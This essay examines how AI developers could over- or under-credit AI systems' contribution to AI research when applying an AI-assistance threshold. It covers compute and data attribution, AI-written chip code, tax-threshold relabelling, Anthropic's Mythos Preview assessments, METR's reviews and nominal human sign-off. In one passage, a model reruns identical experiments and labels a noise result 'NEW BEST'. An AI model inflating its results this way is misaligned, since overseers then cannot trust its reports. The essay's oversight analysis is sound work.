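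The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Replacing an LSTM, an older type of network, with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023 and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more as compute grows.

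Because the gain from a method can depend on scale, a developer could truthfully present a small test in which an AI-found method achieves little, and credit the rest of the gain to compute. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. In one extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency gain of the same series of models grows by 63% a year against an LSTM and by 0% against an ordinary transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats scale dependence as a plausible part of the explanation but objects that the experiments are about five orders of magnitude smaller than the runs they are meant to explain.

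The most useful figure for a developer that wants to credit compute is in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. The paper uses data on 809 models to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores in a broad knowledge test. But the compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, which would outweigh almost any other cause, whereas a single year of threefold growth would not.

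Mertens and colleagues also find that compute, date and developer do not explain 32% to 47% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample. This variation is specific to individual models, and they suggest that it includes innovations a company makes over time. It would also include gains from a method that an AI system recently discovered, so the 80–90% figure is of little use for estimating how much AI contributed to one developer's latest model.

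Data raises a similar problem. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public recipes (model design and training settings) and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by 3.7. Independent gains would multiply to a factor of about 44, but the measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15 over six years. Data therefore gets credit for a factor of 12 if its gain is counted before that of recipes, but only about 4 if it is counted after. Patel and Han call the two gains "mostly independent" because adding separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but gains can be independent in test scores without being independent in compute saved. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap, with a combined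 gain of 7.9-fold where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7-fold.

Even the overall rate at which better software (methods and data together) reduces the compute needed is very uncertain. Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Similar estimates can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply that costs halve every 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that two concern the efficiency of training and the third the efficiency of running a finished model.

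This uncertainty could affect whether a developer is judged to have crossed a threshold. Suppose a developer's training compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, the rate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites for the total stock of AI chips. Suppose also that index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of the product of compute and software efficiency. Software then accounts for 37% of the year's gain if efficiency doubled and 77% if it rose 50-fold. For an 18-point gain, that is 6.6 to 13.8 points, including improvements people found without AI help. Neither a developer nor a regulator can therefore settle a case near a 10-point threshold by quoting an industry average.

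### AI help inside the compute and data lines

Separating the effects of compute and methods is even harder when AI systems helped produce the compute or data. Attributing that help to compute or data alone understates AI's contribution, even if every total is correct.

| Input | Line where it would normally fall | Record that would show its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Training data written by a model | Data | Which model wrote each batch, when, and who designed the process |
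| Chip code sped up by a model | Compute | The code's change history, with the speed of a full training run before and after |
| Compute freed by AI-made efficiencies | Compute | The capacity recovered, and the allocation records showing which projects received it |

Developers openly train models on data written by other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among its training sources, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as increasingly important to AI research. Epoch AI illustrates how large the gains can be with DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the larger model's contribution appears as an efficiency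 gain that seems to have required no compute.

The drafter has to decide whether this counts as AI help with research. A person may have designed the whole process and used the model only to produce text in bulk. But if a better model writes better data, and that data trains a still better model, then some of the gain credited to data comes from the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to catch. A reasonable compromise is to count the part of the gain that depends on the quality of the model that wrote the data. An auditor could estimate that part by having last year's model write the same batch, training a small model on each version, and comparing the two.

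**Chip code.** AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that generates variants of a program, tests them and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel, a low-level routine that runs on the chip, by 23%, which reduced the training time of Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so an auditor should ask for the effect on a whole run. Researchers often measure compute by the number of arithmetic operations in training. On that measure, faster code looks like more compute because the same chips perform more operations in the same time.

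**Freed compute.** According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's global compute. The effect on AI capability depends on where the recovered compute went. If training Gemini used 10% of Google's compute and received all of the recovered compute, Gemini's training compute would rise by 7%. If the recovered compute went to hosting videos, the savings would have added nothing to Gemini.

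Google disclosed these figures voluntarily, and they are small compared with a stock of chips that more than triples in a year. But small savings can accumulate. Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the company has since used the agent's optimised algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

In a close case, even a modest error of this kind could decide whether a review starts. Suppose a developer gains 18 points in a later year and honestly estimates that compute alone would have given it 9. AI's but-for contribution is then 9, and no review starts. But if 2 of the 9 points credited to compute came from chip code that an AI system wrote, the gain without any AI help would have been 7. The but-for contribution would then be 11, which is over the limit.

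When a developer buys compute with revenue from its AI products, the purchase should be credited to compute under an AI-assistance threshold. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic feedback loop, in which better models earn more money and the money pays for more chips. The loop may well accelerate progress, but no AI system does any research in it.

### Relabelling under a Chinese tax break

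There is good evidence that ordinary companies relabel spending when a threshold rewards it. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that cut a company's income tax rate to 15% if its research and development (R&D) spending reached a set share of its sales. From 2008, the standard rate was 25%, and the required share was 6% for small firms, 4% for medium ones and 3% for large ones.

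The study used confidential tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size group but not at the thresholds for other groups. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies already paid low tax rates, so they had little reason to qualify, and they did not cluster. After the reform removed their advantage, they clustered at 3%.

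Clustering alone could mean that firms really did more research. Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in administrative expenses, where Chinese firms record R&D alongside office equipment, travel and the salaries of administrative staff. If a firm renames some of its travel costs as research, its reported R&D rises and its other administrative costs fall by the same amount. Those other costs fell abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Using a model of firms' choices fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimated that, on average, 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled.

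Chen and colleagues note that a firm might really have moved money from administration into research, or started counting research it had previously overlooked. The drops by themselves are not causal estimates, because firms chose whether to take part. In the years studied, between 50% and 64% of large firms that could have qualified by raising their R&D did not, so the incentive to cross a threshold doesn't show what any particular firm did.

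The study also found no sign that firms manipulated their sales figures, although reporting lower sales would also have raised the ratio. One reason is that the tax authority could compare reported sales with invoices held by a firm's business partners. Firms relabelled costs where the boundary between categories was internal and no outsider held a matching record. An AI developer's purchases of chips, cloud services and electricity are similar to sales, because suppliers keep their own copies of the bills. The boundary between a compute gain and a gain from AI-written chip code is more like the one between research and travel costs, because only the developer's own files show where it lies.

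A regulator could not copy the statistical test, which needs thousands of firms on each side of a threshold, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. It could copy the idea of looking for the category that shrank. If a developer's credit to "data quality" jumps in the same year that its credit to "automated research" falls, the auditor should ask which projects changed labels. Having few developers does make inspection easier. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a threshold could stimulate real research more cheaply than a general tax credit when relabelling was easy, partly because inspectors could concentrate on fewer firms.

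### Checks on a compute or data claim

Before the reporting period begins, the rule or the regulator should specify the order of counting, the list of lines, the baseline recipe, and the line on which each kind of AI-made input falls. It should also define compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. A developer free to choose between these measures could cite whichever had grown faster. Requiring developers to report the figures for AI counted first and AI counted last side by side would add little work once they have both results, and it would let the regulator see how large the joint points are.

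**Rerunning old recipes on new compute.** The three-account calculation needs four results, and the developer already has two, from last year's model and this year's model. The third is last year's recipe on this year's compute, which gives the 6 points in the worked example. The fourth is this year's recipe on last year's compute, which gives the 4 points. The but-for figure requires only the third, which the developer will usually have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

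Patel and Han ran recipes from different years at five compute budgets, repeating the runs to measure random variation. Their largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the 1.3 × 10²² that Gundlach and colleagues use for a 2023 frontier run. Their work therefore shows that the check is feasible, but not that it is accurate at full scale. Because some methods help only in large runs, a rule should set a minimum size for the largest rerun and require a range as well as a best estimate.

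The result also depends on tuning, because every recipe has settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers must adjust for each size of model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers long thought the optimisation method SGD was inherently inferior for training transformers, until later work with the right settings almost closed the gap. A developer can raise the compute-only figure, and so lower AI's share, by tuning the old recipe heavily. A regulator's expert who barely tunes it will get a lower compute-only figure and a larger share for AI. The rule should therefore give both recipes the same tuning budget.

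In practice, both people and AI systems will have changed the recipe during the year, so rerunning the old one shows only the combined effect of all the changes. To isolate the AI contribution, the developer should take this year's recipe, remove only the changes that AI systems found, and run it on this year's compute. This requires a reliable record of which changes came from people and which came from AI systems.

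**Tracing data to its source.** An auditor can pick random batches of training data, ask where each one came from, and check the answers against provenance logs made at the time. For data that the developer bought, the seller's invoice is an independent record of the price and date. The invoice doesn't show whether the seller used a model to write the data, so the contract should require the seller to disclose that. The auditor can then have small models trained with and without the model-written batches to estimate how much those batches contributed. Patel and Han left synthetic data out of their experiments, so their 12-fold figure for data cannot replace that test.

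## Testing credit given to human insight

Ideas leave no purchase records, so a claim that staff made the year's discoveries rests mostly on their memories and the developer's own files. The clearest public example concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model's capabilities had jumped ahead of the company's trend, and Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. It also published its reasoning and several of its weaknesses, so outsiders can test some of the steps.

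### A steeper trend

Anthropic tracks overall capability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores into one number. The April version drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to its leading models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

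The choice of breakpoint matters so much because there are few models to fit. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, and the later slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. That score was uncertain because, as Anthropic disclosed, most benchmarks in the index were too easy to place the new model precisely, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it.

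The pace figures ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, on both sides of the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, so they could not show that the company was under it. The finding depended on what caused the faster pace. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic gave most weight to a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer. After watching staff use Mythos Preview and talking to them, the officer concluded that the model was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. This is evidence about the model's likely effect on its successors, but it doesn't explain the jump in capability that had already happened, which earlier models could have helped to produce. The direct evidence about the cause of that jump was a set of interviews.

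### What researchers can know about their own discoveries

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it had identified and reported that they had made those advances "without significant aid" from the AI models of the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the research details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail, but its account of their testing includes no conclusion from them about who or what deserved the credit.

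Researchers usually remember where an idea came from, but they are less likely to know what would have happened without AI help. Suppose a researcher thinks of a new training method, and AI agents test forty variants of it a month, where the team alone would have tested ten. The ninetieth variant works. The agents reach it in the third month, but the team would have reached it in the ninth. If the training run had to start in the sixth month, the model would have been trained without the method had the team worked alone. The researcher can truthfully say that the idea was human, but AI's but-for contribution is the entire gain from the method.

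Much therefore depends on what counts as "significant" aid, which Anthropic did not define. The models available to its staff were already useful for this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could manage software tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and a year later Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take them 12 hours. Models in that range could save a research team a lot of time without contributing an idea.

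Anthropic also limited its claim to "the gains we can identify" and did not publish how much of the jump those gains explain. In the worked example, a developer might trace 7 of the 18 points to named human discoveries and leave the other 11 untraced. It could then truthfully report that every gain it had identified came from humans, while AI might have contributed anywhere from 0 to 11 points.

One of the outside tests suggests a way to check such claims. Testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem for which researchers already knew five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. They also warned that the task suited automation unusually well, because it was well defined and the model could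 quickly check whether an idea worked.

An assessor could run a similar test on a disputed discovery by giving the problem, as it stood before anyone solved it, to the models that staff had at the time. Repeated failure would support the claim that the insight was human, though it would not show how much the models had sped up the surrounding work. Success would show only that the models could have found the insight. The results for Opus 4.6 modestly support Anthropic's account, since that model is close to the generation in question and found fewer than half of the insights even on a favourable task.

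### Early claims of AI discoveries

In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first appeared, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved the credit once the full timeline was known.

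One of Anthropic's examples of Mythos Preview's failures shows how a claim can become inflated. After finishing an optimisation task, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, in search of a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but labelled a run of 7.473 "NEW BEST". The apparent 1.4% gain was noise, so someone who read only the label would have credited the model with an improvement that did not exist.

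Following up on such claims is good practice, but Anthropic acknowledged that its focus on positive ones introduced some selection bias. Suppose, for example, that ten discoveries add one point each, and careful inspection would credit AI with 40% of each, or 4 points in all. Early impressions credit AI with 60% of five discoveries and 20% of the other five, which also makes 4 points. If the developer inspects only the five with high AI shares, their total falls from 3 points to 2, while the others stay at 1. The overall total drops to 3 points, so the inspections made it less accurate even though each one was honest.

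A finding that a model only carried out a human plan shows that people had the idea, but the model's execution still counts fully towards a but-for contribution if people could not have finished the work in time without it.

### From four times the productivity to less than twice the progress

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI help. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. A geometric mean averages ratios by multiplying them, so answers of 2 times and 8 times average to 4. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and cautioned that quick reactions to such a question would not give reliable figures.

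Progress rises more slowly than productivity because experiments also need compute. Anthropic combined the survey result with its best estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and got an overall progress multiplier below 2. It estimated that reaching 2 in this way would take roughly ten times more uplift than staff reported. It did not publish its estimate of how strongly progress responds.

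A simple formula shows what the company's figures could imply. The formula is an illustration and not Anthropic's own model. Let u be the uplift in researchers' productivity, and suppose that the progress multiplier is u raised to a power e. If e were 1, doubling productivity would double progress, and if e were 0, productivity would make no difference. Ten times more uplift than 4 is 40, so the company's estimate implies

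40^e = 2, and therefore e = ln 2 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.19.

At the reported uplift, the progress multiplier is then 4^0.19, or about 1.3. But an exponent of 0.5 would raise it to 2 with the same survey result.

| Exponent e | Progress multiplier at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double progress | AI's but-for contribution to an 18-point year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 | about 40 | 4.2 points |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 | 6.1 points |
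| 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 7.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 | 9.0 points |
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 10.2 points |

The last column applies each multiplier to the worked example, where the limit is 10 points. A developer allowed to choose its exponent after seeing the survey can report anything from 4 points to just over the limit.

The result depends much less on how one reads "an order of magnitude". If Anthropic meant 5 times more uplift, the multiplier is 1.4, and if it meant 20 times, 1.2. The dispute is therefore about the exponent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that a fourfold speedup of this kind would raise overall progress about 1.75 times, which corresponds to an exponent near 0.4. His estimate supports Anthropic's finding that the multiplier was below 2, but it leaves much less room for uplift to grow before progress doubles. Doubling would take an uplift of 5.7,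 which one or two better models might reach, whereas an uplift of 40 would probably be years away at any ordinary pace of improvement.

The survey figure could also be wrong. If staff overestimated their uplift and the true figure was 2.5, even an exponent of 0.5 would give a multiplier of only 1.6. The exponent may also change over time. It would fall if AI made research labour so plentiful that compute became the only constraint, and rise if AI systems chose experiments so well that each one needed less compute. Developers cannot easily estimate the exponent from past data, because their headcount and compute usually grew together. A rule that accepts this kind of argument should therefore set a range for the exponent before the developer runs its survey, and require the developer to report the multiplier at both ends of the range.

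### How a survey can lean

An earlier Anthropic finding relied even more heavily on staff opinion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low" for Opus 4.6. The model had passed most of the automated tests that the company had used to rule out dangerous ability, so Anthropic based the rating mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR examined that survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026).

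The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 45%, they would all have chosen that answer. METR recommended letting people enter any percentage, or at least adding an option for chances below 1%.

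The survey's wording also favored a low-risk result. Its title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line described staff's answers as a main input in ruling that level out or in. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could plausibly lead people to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they had meant, but did not follow up with the people who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR, which had seen only summaries of the exchanges, worried that staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case. Anthropic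 told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that the company had wrongly counted this missing response as a negative one.

METR called the sample size, the framing and the selective follow-up minor issues. It considered the coarse answer options more significant, as well as its doubt that staff can judge how AI affects their own work. That doubt came from running controlled trials on developers' productivity. A third significant issue was a gap in the argument. Even if AI cannot fully replace researchers, it could still dramatically speed them up. METR gave the example of AI systems that carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. Staff could then truthfully claim every important insight, even if AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

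METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, even though the survey was weak evidence for that conclusion. It relied on its own tests of the model, and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

Anthropic handled the equivalent survey for Mythos Preview differently. One of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. The company suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with staff, as they had last time, but it published them unchanged without doing so. This is better practice because readers can see the disagreement and judge the company's explanation themselves.

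### The August report and METR's reply

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company's new Risk Report covered models as of July 15. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems.

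Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated AI research as low, but with less confidence than before. One reason for the lower confidence, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, is that the company's most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A newer test, CoBench, measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, an unreleased internal model. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

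The company still believed that AI had not caused the Mythos jump. Mowshowitz reports that the company's index now showed its Opus models on the old trend line and Mythos several months ahead of that line. This pattern gives no sign that the jump had started a compounding loop by then, but it doesn't show what caused the jump.

Anthropic let METR read a private version of the report, in which the company was less sure of its position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

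In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible early warning, while its most acute concern is a far larger acceleration, with an effective scale-up of a thousandfold or much more within a year.

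METR published its own estimate the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to read it.

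"Most of the acceleration" implies a rough progress multiplier. With the earlier pace set at 1, the new pace is 2. If AI supplied more than half of the increase, the pace without that extra help would have been below 1.5, so the multiplier is more than 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.33. If AI supplied the whole increase, the multiplier is 2. Both figures are too low if AI was already helping during the earlier period. For example, if AI had raised the earlier pace by 10% and then supplied the whole increase, the multiplier relative to no AI help would be 2.2.

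Anthropic's position had also moved. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra personally interprets METR's findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

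None of this shows that Anthropic misattributed gains on purpose. Its public statement in August agreed with its private central estimate, and it allowed METR to publish a less favourable verdict. METR also read a fuller version of the report, a step the company's policy requires only after a threshold is crossed. But the public statement left out how close the estimate was to the limit. Someone who read that AI's effect had not yet reached a factor of 2 could reasonably have assumed it was 1.3 or 1.5.

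### Questions for an assessor

When a developer claims that people were responsible for a gain, an assessor should ask at least the following questions.

- How many index points do the named human discoveries explain? The developer can remove each one from the recipe and measure the loss in smaller training runs. Points that nobody has traced should have their own line in the account and not go to people by default.
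- What would staff have finished without AI help by the date the training run began? The answer should include how many experiments led to each discovery and how long people would have taken to run them.
- Who questioned the researchers, and in what words? The interviewer should not report to the person who decides whether the company has crossed the threshold. Everyone involved should get the same neutral questions, and any follow-up should cover reassuring and worrying answers alike.
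- Has anyone examined the discoveries credited to people as closely as those credited to AI? If not, the assessor can draw a random sample from each group and ask for the full timeline of both.
- What exponent, or equivalent assumption, converts productivity into progress? The developer should state when it chose the figure, what evidence supports it, and what value would reverse the finding.
- Did AI already contribute during the baseline period? If so, the developer should estimate that contribution and add it back, because a doubling over a year with some AI help is more than a doubling over a year with none.
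- How close is the estimate to the limit, and how wide is its range? Estimates of 1.2 and 1.97 are both below 2, but at 1.97 a small error in the survey or the index would change the answer.

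## Telling real human decisions from nominal sign-off

A developer can credit a gain to humans while admitting that an AI system had the idea, simply by treating a person's approval as the decisive step. In the worked example, AI's but-for contribution was 12 points and the limit was 10. Suppose 7 of those 12 points depend on proposals that an AI system wrote and a person approved. If the developer counts those proposals as human contributions because a person approved them, only 5 points remain and no review follows, although the code, the training run and the finished model are the same either way.

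Nominal sign-off is human approval that did not change the AI's proposal and was unlikely to do so. The second condition is needed because careful reviewers also approve sound proposals unchanged. They differ from nominal reviewers in how they would have handled a bad proposal, which their approval of a good one does not show.

Some measures of research automation already treat approved work as AI-led. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Anthropic has adopted this scale and says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The share had been below 1% in February, and none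 of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude models did the grading, and the figure is a share of tasks, not of index points. Still, a developer that publishes such figures would struggle to argue that approval turns the same work into human work.

### Four roles

People can take part in a discovery in at least four ways, and a rule should treat them differently.

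| Role | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Asking for a cheaper training run | Does not make the method human, unless the instruction already contained it |
| Originating the idea | Proposing a new order for the training data | The best starting evidence of whose gain it is |
| Choosing among options | Picking one of fifty proposals | Real human work, reported on its own line and not subtracted from AI's contribution |
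| Approving | Signing off the chosen proposal | No credit for the idea, however careful the review |

Under the but-for method, human approval cannot by itself reduce AI's contribution. Without the AI system's proposal, staff would have had nothing to approve, and the gain would not have happened unless they had found the same technique themselves in time. Assessors still need to know who did what. They can seldom rerun a year without AI help, so the division of work is some of their best evidence of how that year would have gone.

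AI systems can fill these roles too. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. If a team comes up with fifty ideas and an AI system picks the one that works, AI's but-for contribution may be large even though the idea came from the team.

Chan and colleagues also propose a survey for high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, which a company could add to its existing sign-off forms. Staff would tick separate boxes if AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the decision memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant modification. The answers taken together can show how much of the decision was left to people. For example, a researcher who picks from fifty AI proposals after reading an AI-written memo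 in favour of one of them is close to merely approving the AI's choice. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate AI's part, and an AI-assistance threshold would also give their employer a legal reason to understate it.

### Direction and selection as research work

Developers can reasonably reply that choosing what to work on is the hardest part of research. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research taste, which includes judging which problems matter and which results to trust. It also reports that its staff and models now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue, which makes choosing well more important.

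Some usage data supports the reply. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier on about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, sessions led by novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions led by people with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. Most of these users were not frontier researchers, but the pattern suggests that good direction changes results.

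Setting a project's direction does not fully explain its results, though. In a safety project that Anthropic described, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Two human researchers then closed about 23% of the measured performance gap in a week, while AI agents working on the same problem closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. Setting the direction was the only meaningful human role in the agents' work, but it cannot explain the difference in results because both groups worked on the same problem. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it is better evidence of who did the work than of the work's value.

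Researchers' advantage over models in day-to-day judgement may also be shrinking. Anthropic compared researchers' next steps with models' suggestions at 129 moments when the researcher had sent a session off course. A Claude judge preferred the suggestion 51% of the time when it came from the company's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it came from Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

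### Hard cases

Suppose a researcher picks one of fifty AI-generated ideas, and it adds 3 points. The AI system's own first choice would have added 2, and the best idea the team had without AI would have added 0.5. The researcher's selection contributed 3 − 2 = 1 point, and AI's but-for contribution was 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. Both figures are correct, and they overlap, as but-for contributions often do. The developer can truthfully claim 1 point for human selection, but the threshold counts AI help, so 2.5 points go into the total.

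To measure selection in this way, the developer must save the AI system's ranking before the researcher sees it. If the researcher takes the top-ranked idea in 48 rounds out of 50, selection has probably added little. If the researcher often departs from the ranking, the developer can use small training runs to test whether those choices did better than the top-ranked ideas.

The amount of rewriting an AI system's proposal receives is a poor guide to how much AI contributed. A researcher can rewrite every line of the system's code and keep its idea, or change one assumption and turn a failure into a success. Suppose the original draft would have added 0.3 points and the rewritten version adds 2. AI's but-for contribution may be close to zero if the researcher's dated notes already contained the central step, or the full 2 points if the draft supplied that step and nobody would otherwise have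 thought of it.

When the evidence cannot settle this, the rule needs a default. Crediting AI with only the 0.3 points is easy to measure, but it would encourage a developer to have staff rework every proposal, perhaps with the help of another AI system. Crediting AI with the full 2 points will sometimes be unfair to the researcher. If the threshold only triggers a review, over-counting unclear cases does less harm than missing them, so the full figure is the safer default. If it triggers a halt, the drafter might reasonably choose differently.

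Some goals already contain the method. "Make training more stable" leaves the method open, but "raise the learning rate more slowly over the first thousand steps" specifies it, and an AI system that carries out that instruction has not originated anything. An assessor can test an instruction by giving it to a much weaker model. If that model arrives at the same method, either the instruction contained the idea or the idea was obvious.

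### Token review in data protection law

European data protection law also gives organisations a reason to place a person at the end of an automated process. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. A lender could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee sign every refusal.

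Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) says European and British regulators advise that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also quotes European guidance that when people exercise their right to human intervention, the reviewer must have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

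The UK has since put the point into statute. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that a person must be able to have real influence on the decision before it takes effect, and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

The regulator published more detailed draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. *Automated decision-making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists four requirements. The reviewer must look at the decision while it can still change, be able to alter the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the relevant data. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* adds that ad hoc spot checks are not enough. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*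 notes that designing or building the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because that work comes before any particular decision. By analogy, a research manager who tells an AI system to adopt every change that passes a fixed set of tests has not made the later choices about which changes to adopt.

Organisations can get this wrong without meaning to. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The employers did not realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

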